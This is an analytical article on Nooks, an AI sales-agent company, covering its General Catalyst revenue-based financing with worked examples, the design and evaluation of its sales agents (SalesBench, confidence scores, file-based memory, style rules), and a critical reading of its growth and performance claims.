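A games company can often trace a new player to the ad they tapped. In business software, a buyer might see an ad in January, take a cold call in March and sign in September. If the company's marketing money comes from two sources, the sale could be attributed to either one.

The simplest remedy is to pay a share of all the marketing and count everyone who signs up in the period, so that nobody has to argue over whether the marketing won a particular buyer. Lemonade's 2023 agreement came close to this, covering up to 80% of all the company's spending on winning customers. But this method also counts people who would have signed up anyway, perhaps because a friend recommended the product.

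Suppose a fifth of the flat cohort in the example would have signed up without any marketing. The fund takes 60% of their payments too, or $72,000 a month. The company's total bill is still capped at $9.6 million, but the fund reaches that cap in 27 months instead of the 34 it would have taken with only the customers its money brought in. If a cohort never reaches the cap, the company gives up money it would otherwise have kept, which reduces the fund's loss.

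### Does cheap marketing money lead to waste?

The company in the example pays 20% of the budget and keeps 40% of the revenue until the fund reaches its cap. If a campaign costs $10 million, the company recovers its $2 million once the cohort has paid $5 million. A manager who looked only at the company's cash could approve campaigns that lose almost half their cost. The risk is greater if the manager's bonus or the next share sale depends on how fast the company grows.

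The fund can protect itself by requiring the company to pay part of every budget, limiting the size of each cohort, and checking early payments before it funds many more months. A company that wastes the money is also less likely to get more on good terms.

Lemonade shows little sign of waste. It spent $64.4 million on growth in the second quarter of 2026, 30% more than a year earlier, while its annual premiums grew by 32%. In its letter to shareholders, Lemonade says that a new customer is still worth about three times the cost of winning one. That ratio is harder to verify than the growth figures because it relies on management's forecast of what customers will pay over many years, and it would be slow to reflect a decline in the quality of new customers.

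### What is left for the company?

The fund takes its share of a cohort's revenue in the first two or three years, when the company might have used the money for engineers or support staff. A bank considering a later loan to the company will also notice that much of the revenue from recent customers already belongs to the fund.

If the company in the example finances the same $10 million budget every month, it receives $8 million a month from the fund and at first pays back very little. After 23 months it has received about $93 million more than it has paid. From month 24 it pays more than it receives, and from month 28 it pays $9.6 million a month while still receiving $8 million. The company can keep receiving more than it pays only if its marketing budget keeps growing.

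Stopping is even harder, because a company whose funding ended after 28 months would have to pay the full $10 million for the next month's marketing itself. Meanwhile, the fund would keep taking 60% of the revenue from customers acquired over more than two years, until it had collected about another $133 million. Lemonade has avoided such a gap by arranging for Hannover Re's funding to begin the day after General Catalyst's commitment ends.

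General Catalyst replies that the company can spend the cash it saves on better products or keep it in the bank as protection. Either would help, but the $93 million comes early, and a board used to spending it may find the later months uncomfortable.

### When old customers stop being a guide

The fund uses the behavior of earlier customer cohorts to decide how much to advance and on what terms. That record can become useless if the company starts selling a different product, moves from small customers to large ones, or faces a rival that charges half as much.

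The Customer Value Fund's gains are capped, so it can't count on one very successful company to make up for many such mistakes, as a venture capital fund can. In the example it makes $1.6 million on a good cohort and loses $2.6 million on the weak one, so it loses money if more than about 38% of its cohorts are that weak. It can spread its money over insurance, games, healthcare and software, and it can stop funding a company whose recent cohorts pay badly. But by the time it sees a problem, it may have paid for several more months of marketing, and some changes would hurt many clients at once. If AI made it much easier for businesses to switch software suppliers, for example, cohorts would shrink across the whole industry.

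Other firms that finance young companies without buying shares have run into trouble. Several started when interest rates were close to zero, and Axios attributes their later difficulties to rising costs of capital and unstable customers. Clearco, a Canadian firm, had raised money from SoftBank's Vision Fund and expanded to Australia and Europe by 2021. It then laid off staff, replaced executives, withdrew to North America and had to raise new money in 2023. Pipe, an American rival, stopped lending directly the same year.

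General Catalyst deals with larger companies than Clearco did, and its backers can presumably wait longer for their money than Clearco's lenders could. It also promises to absorb losses that a lender would try to recover from the client, so accurate forecasts matter more to it. Sales are easiest to forecast when a company keeps selling the same thing to the same kind of buyer, but Nooks launched a new product for a different group of salespeople on the day it announced its funding.

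## 2025 to August 2026: from assistant to agent

When Nooks sold shares in October 2024, it was telling customers that its products were assistants, not agents. Its engineers changed their minds within a year. *Cracking the hard problem*, Nooks's engineering report of 25 August 2026, puts the turning point in mid-2025, when Anthropic's Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro became able to work on a task for hours with little human help. Earlier models could draft an email or summarise a call, but the company didn't trust them with a whole job.

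An agent also needs tools. Nooks had a dialer, but many of its customers planned and sent their emails in other companies' programs, mainly Outreach and Salesloft. A Nooks agent could therefore have done only part of the job.

### Replacing the fixed sequence

Nooks called its replacement for those programs AI Sequencing. Nooks' *December Product Release* (2025) listed it as a new feature, and the company formally launched it in February 2026 together with the Agent Workspace, a single program where salespeople and AI agents research, write to and call buyers.

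An ordinary sequencing program sends the dental chain its five messages on the planned days, regardless of what the operations manager says in the meantime. Dan Lee gave GTMnow the example of a buyer who mentions on a call that she is about to go on maternity leave. The old program would set a reminder to contact her later. Lee wants the software to suggest sending her a gift, work out who else is involved in the decision, and call people on her team.

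To do this, the software needs the content of calls as well as emails. According to Nooks' *Introducing AI Sequencing*, the workspace uses both, along with CRM records and outside research. It keeps the templates, task lists and reports of the older programs and adds "plays", which start automatically when something happens at a potential customer. *2X Booked Meetings from AI Sequencing*, a Nooks sales page, gives the example of a play that starts when someone takes a new job. The software waits 30 days, drafts an email to the person and adds them to a sequence.

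More than 100 teams had switched to AI Sequencing by the launch, and Lee said that 70% of customers wanted to use it. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that Nooks had grown from 90 to about 200 employees in a year and that, by the company's own account, its revenue had grown sixfold since the October 2024 financing. Over 16 months, that is about 3.8-fold a year, close to the fourfold pace of 2024. Nooks forecast that its revenue would nearly triple in 2026, which would be a slowdown, though an ordinary one for a company of this size.

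Lee also thought that AI Sequencing would make customers less likely to leave. He said salespeople at a new customer sent about 40% of the AI's emails unedited, and that this share had risen to 70% as the software learned and would soon reach 90%. A customer who switched to a rival, he argued, would fall back to 40%. If he is right, General Catalyst's fund would also benefit, because it gets its money back only from customers who stay. But a rival could learn much of a salesperson's style from the emails they have already sent.

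In the same interview, Lee said that AI couldn't close deals, "at least not yet". Nine months later, Nooks launched Node for account executives, the salespeople who close deals.

### An assistant that works overnight

Nooks (2026) launched the AI Assistant on 20 May, although it had listed a chat feature of that name in February. A salesperson gives it a company and a goal, such as a first meeting with a dental chain. The assistant reads the company's CRM record, past calls and recent news, chooses whom to contact, writes the emails and adds the people to sequences. It can do this overnight and have the messages ready to send in the morning. A manager can also ask which approaches are working and turn the answer into a play for the whole team.

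The assistant runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nooks concedes that any competitor can use the same models, but argues that its advantage is the recordings, emails, sequences and CRM entries it has on each account, which a general chatbot doesn't have. The other suppliers it names include Temporal, which coordinates the steps of long tasks, and Elastic, which provides the search.

In its engineering report, Nooks says it tested the assistant on its own sales team and a few early customers, who liked it. Usage records then showed that salespeople spent most of their time on cases the assistant couldn't handle. They asked which of several conflicting facts was true, what to do after a decision-maker had said "not now", and why an email didn't sound like them. The company put off a release to all customers and spent "the next few months" on these problems. It gives no dates, so it is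 unclear whether the version announced in May included the fixes.

### Buying a company that makes simulated buyers

In August Nooks bought FullyRamped, a company founded in 2024 that made AI voices that played the buyer in practice sales calls. Nooks (2026) announced that FullyRamped's founder, Aaron Marks, would join its product team. The terms were not disclosed, according to Pulse 2.0's *Nooks Acquires FullyRamped To Expand Revenue Agent Platform*.

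Nooks had offered such practice since 2024. In April 2026, *5 Best AI Roleplay Tools for Sales Training* (Zapanta, 2026), a comparison on Nooks's own website, put Nooks first and left out FullyRamped. In explaining the purchase, Lee praises FullyRamped's specially trained voices but writes more about what Marks can do for agents in other parts of selling (Nooks, 2026), so Nooks may have wanted the engineer at least as much as the product.

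Simulated buyers could also train AI agents. An agent could hold thousands of practice conversations, each with a result within minutes, before it contacted a real person. Nooks didn't announce such a plan in August, but its November homepage lists simulation among the ways its agents improve. The risk is that an agent learns to persuade the model that plays the buyer, which may raise different objections from a real finance director.

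### Why selling is harder than coding for an agent

Nooks's engineers had seen coding agents improve quickly and expected the same in sales. They now think this was naive, and Nooks gives the reasons in its engineering report.

A coding agent can read every line of the program it is changing, but a sales agent can't see whether the operations manager has mentioned the product to her boss, or whether the chain has promised this year's budget to somebody else. Lee and Loreal Lynch, who became the company's marketing chief in the summer of 2026, like to compare selling to chess. Poker would be a closer comparison, because chess players can both see the whole board and Lee admits that a salesperson never can.

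Feedback is also slow. A programmer's tests show within seconds whether a change works, while a sales approach may take weeks to produce a result, and one result proves little. Suppose the usual approach wins a meeting with 10% of companies and a new one wins a meeting with 12%. A sales team would have to try each approach on about 3,900 companies to detect that difference reliably. At GitLab's pace of 75 companies per representative each quarter, the test would occupy more than a hundred representatives for three months.

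A sales agent can propose a call, an email, a LinkedIn message, a set of slides, a gift or an invitation to an event, and the criteria for a good choice differ for each.

The contrast slightly overstates how easily code can be checked, since a program can pass every test and still do something its users didn't want. But it does explain why a method that relies on fast, automatic marking works badly in sales. It also fits poorly with the company's marketing. Six days before the engineering report, Lynch (2026) wrote in *Sales Is a Game of Chess. Can AI Learn to Play?* that the bottleneck in sales was execution, not intelligence. Yet two of the three problems the engineers describe, finding out what is true about a buyer and deciding what to do about it, depend on intelligence.

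### A score of 97% that salespeople didn't believe

On SalesBench, Nooks's own test, the agent answered 97% of the factual questions correctly and made nothing up. (An unrelated benchmark, also called *SalesBench*, has AI agents sell life insurance to simulated buyers.) But salespeople told Nooks that the agent felt wrong "half the time", and they checked all of its output.

The engineers found several causes. One was that the people who prepared the answer key had limited time to look for each answer, so when the agent responded "I don't know", they often agreed. In many of these cases, a determined search would have found the answer in a LinkedIn conversation or one of many recorded calls.

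The records also contradict each other. Suppose an AE asks which scheduling software the dental chain uses now. On a call two years ago, an office manager who has since left named one product. A hurried note from two months ago lists another, misspelled. The note is newer, but the office manager used the software every day. An agent that takes the first answer it finds will sometimes be right, but only by luck.

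Some statements need interpretation even when nothing contradicts them. Whether "we don't have the budget" is a brush-off may depend on the speaker's tone, which a transcript doesn't record.

An agent's accuracy also depends on how hard the questions are. If it gets 97% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and half of all questions are hard, it is right 73.5% of the time. For it to be wrong half the time, nearly every question would have to be hard. Salespeople may well have saved their hard questions for the agent, as the usage records suggest, or they may have remembered its mistakes better than its successes. Either way, they had good reason to check its answers, because nothing marked the wrong ones.

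### The harder test

To build a better test, the engineers searched customers' data for answers that change over time, sources that disagree, and cases where the agent reached two different conclusions from the same evidence. They then showed human labellers both lines of reasoning and asked which was right, so the labellers no longer had to search the records from scratch.

This is quicker and probably more accurate, but if both lines of reasoning miss the same old phone call, the labeller is likely to miss it too. The correct answer is also only the best reading of the seller's records. Nooks doesn't mention checking the answers with any buyers.

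The hard cases became SalesBench Verified, which Nooks describes as a subset of SalesBench. The original agent scored below 50% on it. If the labels had stayed the same, cases this hard could have made up no more than 6% of the original test, because failing half of them would otherwise have pushed the agent's overall error rate above 3%. So few hard cases would probably not have revealed the problem.

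After the redesign, the agent scored between 72% and 79% on the hard cases. That is a large improvement, but the agent still gets more than one in five wrong. Nooks doesn't say how many questions the test contains, which models it used, or whether the engineers held back some questions while improving the agent. If they tuned the agent on the cases they scored it on, it will do worse on new ones.

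### Teaching the agent to say when it is guessing

An agent that is wrong a quarter of the time can still be useful if it flags the answers that are likely to be wrong. Nooks therefore had its agent attach a confidence score to every fact. Such scores are well calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right.

The engineers tried three technical ways to get the score. They calculated it from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, measured how often several answers differed, and used a second model to check the first. All three did worse than a carefully worded prompt asking the model to rate its confidence.

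Nooks points out that Tian and colleagues had found something similar in 2023, on trivia and science questions. Developers train chat models with human ratings, which push a model towards the answers people prefer. This distorts the internal probabilities, so a model may give 99% to an answer it gets right only 80% of the time. The confidence it states in words turned out to be more accurate, and cut the usual measure of error by about half. That measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and results. If half the answers claim 90% and 70% of them are right, while the other half claim 60% and 60% are right, the error is

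0.5 × |0.9 − 0.7| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

Nooks says its own sales data showed the same pattern, but it didn't publish the measurements. It has since moved to a better method, which it doesn't describe.

Salespeople now see a flag on doubtful answers and can trust the rest. How much this helps depends on how many of the wrong answers are flagged. For example, the agent might answer 100 hard questions, get 25 wrong and flag 30. If the flags catch 20 of the 25 mistakes, 93% of the 70 unflagged answers are correct. If they catch only 10, the figure is 79%, barely above the 75% accuracy without flags. Nooks reports that salespeople stopped feeling they had to check everything, but it doesn't report how often unflagged answers are wrong, so it's unclear whether their trust is justified.

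The new system was also slow and expensive, especially for facts that keep changing. Nooks promised to explain in its next post how it had reduced the cost.

### Why salespeople couldn't correct the agent's plans

Once the agent has the facts, it has to choose how to act on them. A small company may welcome a second call within two days, while a large one may find that pushy and need weeks between contacts. The engineers first borrowed a method from coding agents, in which the agent writes a plan and the user corrects it before work begins.

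Salespeople found the plans useful to read but were bad at editing them. They often couldn't explain why they preferred one approach, and in the same situation one might delete a recommended step that another moved to the top of the list. The agent couldn't infer from such edits which fact about the buyer had prompted them.

This result also counts against an idea Lee had described in February. He told GTMnow that the software would suggest about three moves and learn from the one the salesperson picked, much as Netflix learns from which recommended film a viewer chooses. Netflix is trying to predict what the viewer likes, and the viewer's choice is direct evidence of that. An AI sales agent has to predict what will work on the buyer, and the salesperson's choice is only an opinion about that, which another salesperson may not share.

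The engineers turned to past deals instead. They converted CRM records, call transcripts, notes and buyer details into files that the agent can search and open as needed, the way coding agents use a program's files. If the dental chain stops answering after a demonstration, the agent can look for similar chains that went quiet at the same stage and read what the salespeople did next. Nooks says this worked much better than asking salespeople to describe their strategy.

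### The strategy evaluator

On its own, the agent tended to propose everything from personal gifts to contacting several people at once, whether or not it suited the buyer. Nooks therefore built a separate tool, the strategy evaluator, to screen the agent's proposals. It estimates each move's chance of leading to a sale, based on how similar moves turned out with similar accounts of the same sales team, and drops the weak ones.

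Past deals can mislead such a tool because salespeople don't choose their moves at random. The invented numbers below describe 100 deals, half with interested buyers and half with uninterested ones. Gifts have no effect in this example, but salespeople mostly send them to buyers who are already interested.

| | Gift sent | Sales after a gift | No gift | Sales without a gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
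| Interested buyers (half of them buy) | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Uninterested buyers (a tenth of them buy) | 10 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| All buyers | 50 | 21 (42%) | 50 | 9 (18%) |

A tool that used only the bottom row would calculate that gifts more than double the chance of a sale. Nooks says its evaluator compares similar cases, which corrects this error if the records show which buyers were interested. Often they won't, because a buyer's real interest is part of the hidden information that makes selling hard.

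The evaluator also has little data on new moves. A team can't learn much from having sent three gifts, or anything from video messages if it has never tried one. A tool that scores moves by their history will tend to favour familiar ones, although Nooks says that the evaluator keeps recommendations realistic "without sacrificing creativity".

Nooks backtested the evaluator, checking its predictions against deals whose outcomes were already known. The August report gives no accuracy figure for the evaluator. Nooks promised a later post on how the backtesting works. By November it was advertising a research section on its website, with benchmarks, methods and lessons from more than a billion sales interactions.

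### Memory in searchable files

The files also serve as the agent's memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a deal that lasts nine months may produce more than that. A common remedy is to have the model summarise what has happened so far and continue from the summary. But nobody can know in advance which details will matter months later, so the summary may leave out important ones.

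Developers can store the details outside the model in several ways. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions about building designs, groups them into systems that search by similarity of meaning, systems that link facts in a network, and systems that keep plain text files. Nooks chose files, and some recent research supports that choice.

*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) tested about the simplest version possible. The agent summarises its work whenever its space fills up, but also copies every message and result into a plain text log. It can later search the log for a word or pattern, using a tool modelled on grep, a search command programmers have used for decades. The paper compared a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, using this memory with the same model using summaries alone, before and after training each version to use its memory well.

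| Task | Summaries only, before training | With log, before training | Summaries only, after training | With log, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall an exact value | 10.9% | 93.9% | 13.9% | 97.4% |
| Find and count entries in service logs | 6.6% | 75.0% | 6.6% | 95.3% |
| Research three questions in one session | 45.2% | 40.9% | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| Answer questions about another agent's work | 41.7% | 45.8% | 45.2% | 46.1% |

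The log helps enormously when the agent needs an exact detail, such as the price the operations manager mentioned in March. It adds almost nothing in the last row, where many questions are about causes and changes, such as "Why did this deal stall?", because a summary can preserve those. On this evidence, searchable files will make a sales agent much better at recalling the details of a deal, but will improve its understanding of the deal only slightly.

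Yang and colleagues report that the log beats summaries by 8.8 points on the research task after training. But the version with summaries was ahead before training, and training made it worse. Nooks uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic that nobody has trained on this particular log, so the figures from before training may be the better guide, although those models are far stronger than the one in the experiment.

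Searching by words can also miss facts that are phrased differently. If the finance director said "money is tight until summer", a search for "budget" won't find it, so the agent has to try other phrases. Searches also cost money. In the last task, the agent searched its log about 19 times per record and processed 2.3 times as much text as the version with summaries, for a gain of less than one percentage point. This makes Nooks's complaint that getting every fact right was slow and expensive plausible.

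*LongMemEval-V2* (2026) is closer to Nooks's situation because it tests whether memory can turn an agent into an experienced user of a particular workplace's software. Some of its histories exceed 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A coding agent that handled these histories as files did better than a more conventional search system.

A record that a memory system retrieves may no longer be true. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) argues that memory systems should work out whom a fact belongs to and whether it has expired before the model starts to answer. The paper's system passed all 89 cases of a test introduced in the same paper, which is encouraging but not independent evidence. The dental chain example shows why the argument is sound, since a perfect search would return both software names. Nooks leaves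 more of this judgement to the model and uses the confidence score to warn the salesperson.

An agent may also have the right fact available and fail to use it. In the pilot for *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents did this in 45% to 53% of cases. A sales agent with the same fault could read that the finance director makes the decision and then email the operations manager again. The pilot used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that was already old by then, and newer models probably do better. But a test like SalesBench, which checks whether the agent can state a fact, wouldn't reveal this fault.

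### Emails in the salesperson's own style

A salesperson who asks AI for help with an email will fix a clumsy paragraph before sending it, but if an agent sends emails by itself, the buyer receives the mistakes. Nooks collected more than 500 examples of bad AI messages, with an explanation of what was wrong with each. It found them partly by looking for drafts that salespeople at several customers had repeatedly rejected and replaced with something else.

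Showing these examples to the model before it wrote didn't help much, and sometimes made the results worse. Nooks compares this to telling someone not to think of an elephant. Correcting the agent at the moment it made a mistake did work, a method Nooks took from the coding company Replit. In Replit's version, a small program monitors the agent and gives it a short instruction only when one applies. For example, if a draft to the dental chain opened with two paragraphs about the seller's history, the agent would get one line telling it to start with the clinics.

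The bad examples catch mistakes that any reader would dislike, but they don't show the agent how a particular salesperson writes, which the engineers found hard to learn even from old emails. So when a salesperson has heavily edited a draft, the assistant now proposes a "skill", a short rule about when and how to make the same change in future. An AE who cuts a 200-word email to the dental chain down to 60 might be offered a rule that emails to clinic managers should stay under 80 words. The AE can correct the rule before approving it, for example if only this manager likes short emails. Salespeople who couldn't edit a strategy were good at editing these rules, and they made fewer changes to later emails.

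Approval matters because a single edit is weak evidence of a habit. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a test for personal assistants that also keep their memory in searchable text files, has a similar safeguard. The assistant may save its user's lasting preferences and reusable procedures, but not passing remarks or stories about other people. A sales agent needs to remember a lot about other people, so it has to keep what it learns about the finance director separate from what it learns about the AE.

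Written rules also weaken Lee's argument that customers would lose everything by switching, because a salesperson can read a skill and could presumably paste it into a rival's product.

### What does 96% measure?

Nooks sums up the work on style by saying that 96% of emails are now "sent autonomously without edits". In February, Lee put the share at up to 70%.

The word "autonomously" suggests that nobody reviewed the emails before they went out, but the other evidence is less clear. In May, Nooks described messages that were ready to send in the morning, and screens where salespeople "review, approve, and act". A salesperson may have read and approved an email that went out without edits, in which case the agent didn't work alone. Letting the agent send emails without review requires much more trust.

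The figure also seems to count only sent emails. If the agent drafts 100 emails and the salesperson discards 50, edits two and sends 48 unchanged, then 48 of the 50 sent emails, or 96%, went out unedited, even though the salesperson used fewer than half of the drafts as written. Nooks doesn't say what happens to rejected drafts.

An unedited email also isn't necessarily a good one. Nooks complained in February that salespeople with 100 email tasks a day stop thinking about what each buyer needs. They may approve a dull email because improving it would take three minutes. A rise in the share of unedited emails could therefore come from better writing or from salespeople who have stopped caring.

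Buyers' replies are a better test. Nooks' *How UserEvidence Achieved 4x Reply Rates with AI Sequencing* (2026) reports that one customer's reply rate rose from 0.5% to 2%. That is a useful gain for the seller, but 98% of the emails still got no reply. Salespeople could therefore send nearly all of an agent's emails unedited and still hear back from very few buyers. Nooks promises a doubling of replies on its homepage, so the fourfold gain is probably one of its better cases.

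### Twice as many meetings

At the end of the engineering report, Nooks says that in three months it doubled the number of meetings each of its own salespeople booked. It says early test customers had comparable results, whether they sold to small or large companies.

This is more useful to a buyer of the software than a count of edits, but Nooks reports no control group. Its salespeople may also have had better lists of buyers, more advertising, or newly trained colleagues. They were selling an AI sales product in a year when many companies wanted one. The test customers had agreed to try unfinished software, so they were probably more enthusiastic about it than most.

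It's also unclear which product caused the increase. Nooks was already claiming twice as many meetings for its own SDRs on its sales page for AI Sequencing. That page was online by late May, around the start of the three months covered in the August report. Either meetings per salesperson doubled twice, or the company has attributed the same doubling to two products.

Customers' results vary widely. The November homepage advertises three times more meetings, while a head of sales development quoted on the same page reports a 31% increase. She calls this "huge", and it would be a large increase for most sales teams.

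As with pipeline, the quality of meetings matters as well as the number. If an SDR goes from 10 meetings and four serious deals a month to 20 meetings and five serious deals, meetings double but deals rise by a quarter, and the AEs spend twice as long in first meetings. The August report doesn't include the number of deals that came from the extra meetings.

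## November 2026: the $500 million commitment

Nooks announced the $500 million commitment ten weeks after publishing its engineering report. In the company's *Sales is next*, Dan Lee describes the money as "growth capital", which the Customer Value Fund will recover from the customer value the spending creates, without taking shares. Lee plans to launch new products, sell to large companies, expand abroad and fill more than 100 open jobs.

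He has kept the other terms private. Lemonade's *2025 Form 10 K* discloses more of the terms of its agreement with the same fund.

| Term | Nooks | Lemonade |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | $500 million | $150 million, then $140 million, then $200 million |
| Time in which to draw the money | Undisclosed | 18 months, then one year at a time |
| Share of spending the fund covers | Undisclosed | Up to 80% of "growth spend" |
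| Most the fund can collect | Undisclosed | The advance plus a 16% return |
| Conditions | Undisclosed | "Standard customary" covenants, not listed |
| Company's yearly revenue | Undisclosed | $738 million in 2025 |

Later coverage hasn't filled these gaps. The day after the announcement, Realtid added that OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo had received 83% of the world's startup capital in February, which leaves other AI companies competing for the rest. Lee gave a different reason for the choice, telling Reuters in the report CNA carried that this was the best way to pay for both fast growth and new products.

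### Why Nooks doesn't have $500 million in the bank

If Nooks's agreement works like the fund's others, the company received no money upfront and will receive the full $500 million only if it spends enough on selling.

Nooks may also have to spend the money by a deadline. Lemonade's first commitment ended after 18 months with about $35 million unused, and that amount seems to have lapsed, since the next year had its own limit. When Lemonade extended the agreement in January 2024, it warned shareholders that the arrangement "may not function as expected". The warning is standard legal caution, but it fits financing that depends on future sales.

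Nooks' careers page, *Help the world's best ideas win*, advertises "$570M" from "Kleiner Perkins, General Catalyst +". That figure combines the $500 million commitment with about $70 million that investors paid for shares. Nooks received the $70 million, can spend it on anything and never has to pay it back. The $500 million is a spending limit, and the fund expects to recover whatever Nooks draws, plus a return. Adding the two makes no more sense than a household claiming to have $57,000 because it has $7,000 in savings and a $50,000 credit card limit. The card's terms are harsher, since its holder must repay whatever happens.

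### How much selling would use up $500 million?

If the fund covers at most 80% of Nooks's spending, the highest share that Axios (2024) reported for the fund's clients, using the whole commitment would take at least

$500 million / 0.8 = $625 million

of sales and marketing. At $20 million a month, the top of the range for the fund's typical clients in 2024, that would last 31 months.

The total could be higher, because the fund may not count everything a company spends on selling. In 2025, Lemonade had $224.4 million in sales and marketing expenses, including salaries and office costs, and drew $133 million, or 59% of that, from the fund. The share was 58% in 2024, although Lemonade was well below its limit that year. At 59%, Nooks would have to spend almost $850 million to use the full $500 million.

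Nooks's budget is probably far smaller than these. It had about 200 employees in February. If each cost $250,000 a year with overheads, the staff cost $50 million a year, and sales and marketing might have made up half of that. The table starts from this guess of $25 million and shows when cumulative spending, counted from the following year, would pass $625 million.

| Yearly growth in the sales and marketing budget | Budget in the first year | Total passes $625 million in |
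|---|---|---|
| 50% | $37.5 million | the sixth year |
| Doubling | $50 million | the fourth year |
| Tripling | $75 million | the third year |

To use the full amount within three years, a company of this size would therefore have to grow about as fast as Nooks says it is growing now. If growth slows or the commitment expires sooner, much of the money will stay with General Catalyst.

Nooks's revenue would be a better guide than its headcount, but the company has published only growth rates. Revenue quadrupled in 2023. ARR quadrupled in 2024, according to Mollins (2025), in *Nooks Heads Into 2025 With Record Momentum And Growth*, a company announcement. The pace in 2025 was about 3.8-fold, and Nooks expects to nearly triple its ARR in 2026. Multiplied together, these come to

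4 × 4 × 3.8 × 2.9 = 176.

If Nooks's ARR was $250,000 at the start of 2023, about a year after it began selling to sales teams, it will be $44 million at the end of 2026. A starting ARR of $1 million would give $176 million. The method is crude because it mixes revenue with ARR, and a small error in the starting figure becomes a large one at the end.

Within that range, the commitment is about three to eleven times Nooks's ARR. By comparison, Grammarly's $1 billion was about 1.4 times its yearly revenue, and the $200 million that Lemonade can draw in 2026 is 27% of its 2025 revenue. Unless Nooks is much bigger than this estimate, General Catalyst has based the limit on how large it expects Nooks to become. The fund risks little by doing so if it can stop paying when new customers bring in less than expected, but nobody outside the deal knows whether it can.

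### Which of Lee's plans can the money pay for?

The fund pays for sales and marketing, so it could cover only some of the costs of each of Lee's plans. Nooks would have to pay the rest from its own cash.

| Plan | The fund could pay for | Nooks would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| New products | Advertising, and the salespeople who sell them | Engineers and computing |
| Large companies | Account executives and events | Security features and custom work |
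| Expansion abroad | Local sales teams and campaigns | Translation, legal work and offices |
| More than 100 open jobs | Sales and marketing staff | Everyone else |

Even the middle column depends on the contract. Some agreements might cover advertising but not salaries, which would matter a lot to a company that sells mainly by phone.

The fund can still help with the last column indirectly. If Nooks spends $5 million a month on sales and marketing and the fund pays $4 million of it, that frees $4 million a month of Nooks's own money, enough to employ 160 engineers at $25,000 a month each. Travelperk's finance chief says in a testimonial for General Catalyst that the travel company moved shareholders' money into product and engineering this way.

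The extra cash is temporary. Under the hypothetical terms used earlier, a company with a steady budget of $5 million a month would see its extra cash peak at about $46 million after 23 months. For Nooks, that would still be about two-thirds of everything it has raised by selling shares.

Lee's plans to sell to large companies and expand abroad don't fit well with General Catalyst's own advice. In its essay on the fund, the firm advises companies to finance risks such as engineering and new markets by selling shares, and both plans would take Nooks into markets that are at least partly new to it. Nooks would be safest using the fund's money to sell its established products to its usual customers, and its own cash for the experiments.

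### ARR that nearly triples

Lee says that the company's "customer economics" made the commitment possible. His most impressive figure is the growth rate. Nearly tripling in a year means growth of about 190%, while the median for private software companies that have sold shares to investors is 25%, according to SaaS Capital's *2026 Private SaaS Company Growth Rate Benchmarks* (2026). But growth is easier from a small base, so a fair comparison would use companies with the same ARR. Lee's growth figure was also partly a forecast, because eight weeks of the year were left.

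### Net revenue retention of 135%

The median SaaS company has an NRR of 102%, according to Aleph's *Net revenue retention (NRR) benchmarks for SaaS in 2026* (2026). The median is 108% for companies that charge by usage and 98% for those that charge per user. Nooks has used both kinds of pricing, and its 135% is far above either median. If that figure is right, Nooks's revenue would grow by more than a third a year from existing customers alone.

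The missing number is gross revenue retention, which reflects lost customers and downgrades but excludes upgrades. The SaaS CFO's *Your 88% GRR Benchmark Is Gone. The New Median Is 84%* reports that the median fell four points in 2025. To reach an NRR of 135%, Nooks would need $51 of upgrades for every $100 customers paid last year if its gross retention were 84%, or $40 if it were 95%.

Many of the customers Nooks names, including Cursor, Replit and Glean, are fast-growing AI companies. A customer that doubles its sales team will need more dialers even if it likes the product no better. Some of the 135% may therefore come from the AI boom. If these customers stopped hiring at the same time, many of the fund's cohorts would weaken.

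### More than 2,000 customers

Nooks (2026) reported more than 1,800 customers on 19 August, and the number was more than 2,000 by 4 November. That is an increase of 11% in 11 weeks, or an annual rate of about 65%. If accurate, the count shows that demand goes well beyond a few famous names, but it doesn't measure how much each customer pays or how many have left. It is also unclear what Nooks counts, since Lee writes of 2,000 companies while Nooks's homepage advertises 2,000 "revenue teams", and a large company can have several teams.

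The customer count, combined with the other two figures, helps estimate how much new customers pay. If a company's ARR grows from $100 to $290 in a year with an NRR of 135%, its old customers pay $135 of the final total and new customers pay $155, which is more than 80% of the growth. If the number of customers rises by only 65%, each new one pays about 2.4 times what the average customer paid a year earlier. Even if the number doubles, each new one pays 1.55 times that average.

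So either Nooks won customers much faster earlier in the year, or its new customers are considerably larger than the old ones. If many old customers left and new ones replaced them, the gap would be smaller. Larger customers would help revenue, but they would also make the company's older cohorts less useful for predicting the next ones.

### Three times more pipeline

This figure describes customers' sales, so it is relevant to the financing only because it suggests that customers have a reason to renew. It also can't be evidence for the new agents, because Nooks was already claiming in October 2024 that customers got two to three times more pipeline per salesperson within days of adoption.

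In August the company said the figure came from its customer stories. Companies write such stories about satisfied customers, so they show what is possible rather than typical. Other results on the homepage are smaller, such as 25% more meetings at one customer and 50% more sales opportunities at another. Nooks would need to publish results for all its customers, including each one's starting point and the period measured, before a buyer could expect a tripling.

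General Catalyst presumably had better evidence than any of this, since it can ask for each cohort's costs and payments before it commits money. Pranav Singhvi, the fund's co-head, told Reuters that Nooks had "a highly predictable revenue engine". He has an interest in praising a client, but his fund also loses money if he is wrong, so his judgement is better evidence than a customer story.

### Can dialer sales predict agent sales?

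Singhvi credited the predictable revenue to "the platform", which Nooks formally launched the day he spoke, so the record he had seen must come mostly from older products, beginning with the dialer. Lee is similarly confident because Nooks sells with its own software, and "we know what every dollar turns into", though he can know this only for dollars already spent.

Some of Nooks's sales record probably carries over to the new agents. Nooks will often be selling them to the same heads of sales who bought the dialer, and more than half of its customers already use more than one of its products. Kleiner Perkins, its main investor in 2024, argued that recorded phone calls would help Nooks build later products. An agent that can draw on a buyer's earlier calls is easier to sell to a team whose calls Nooks has already been recording.

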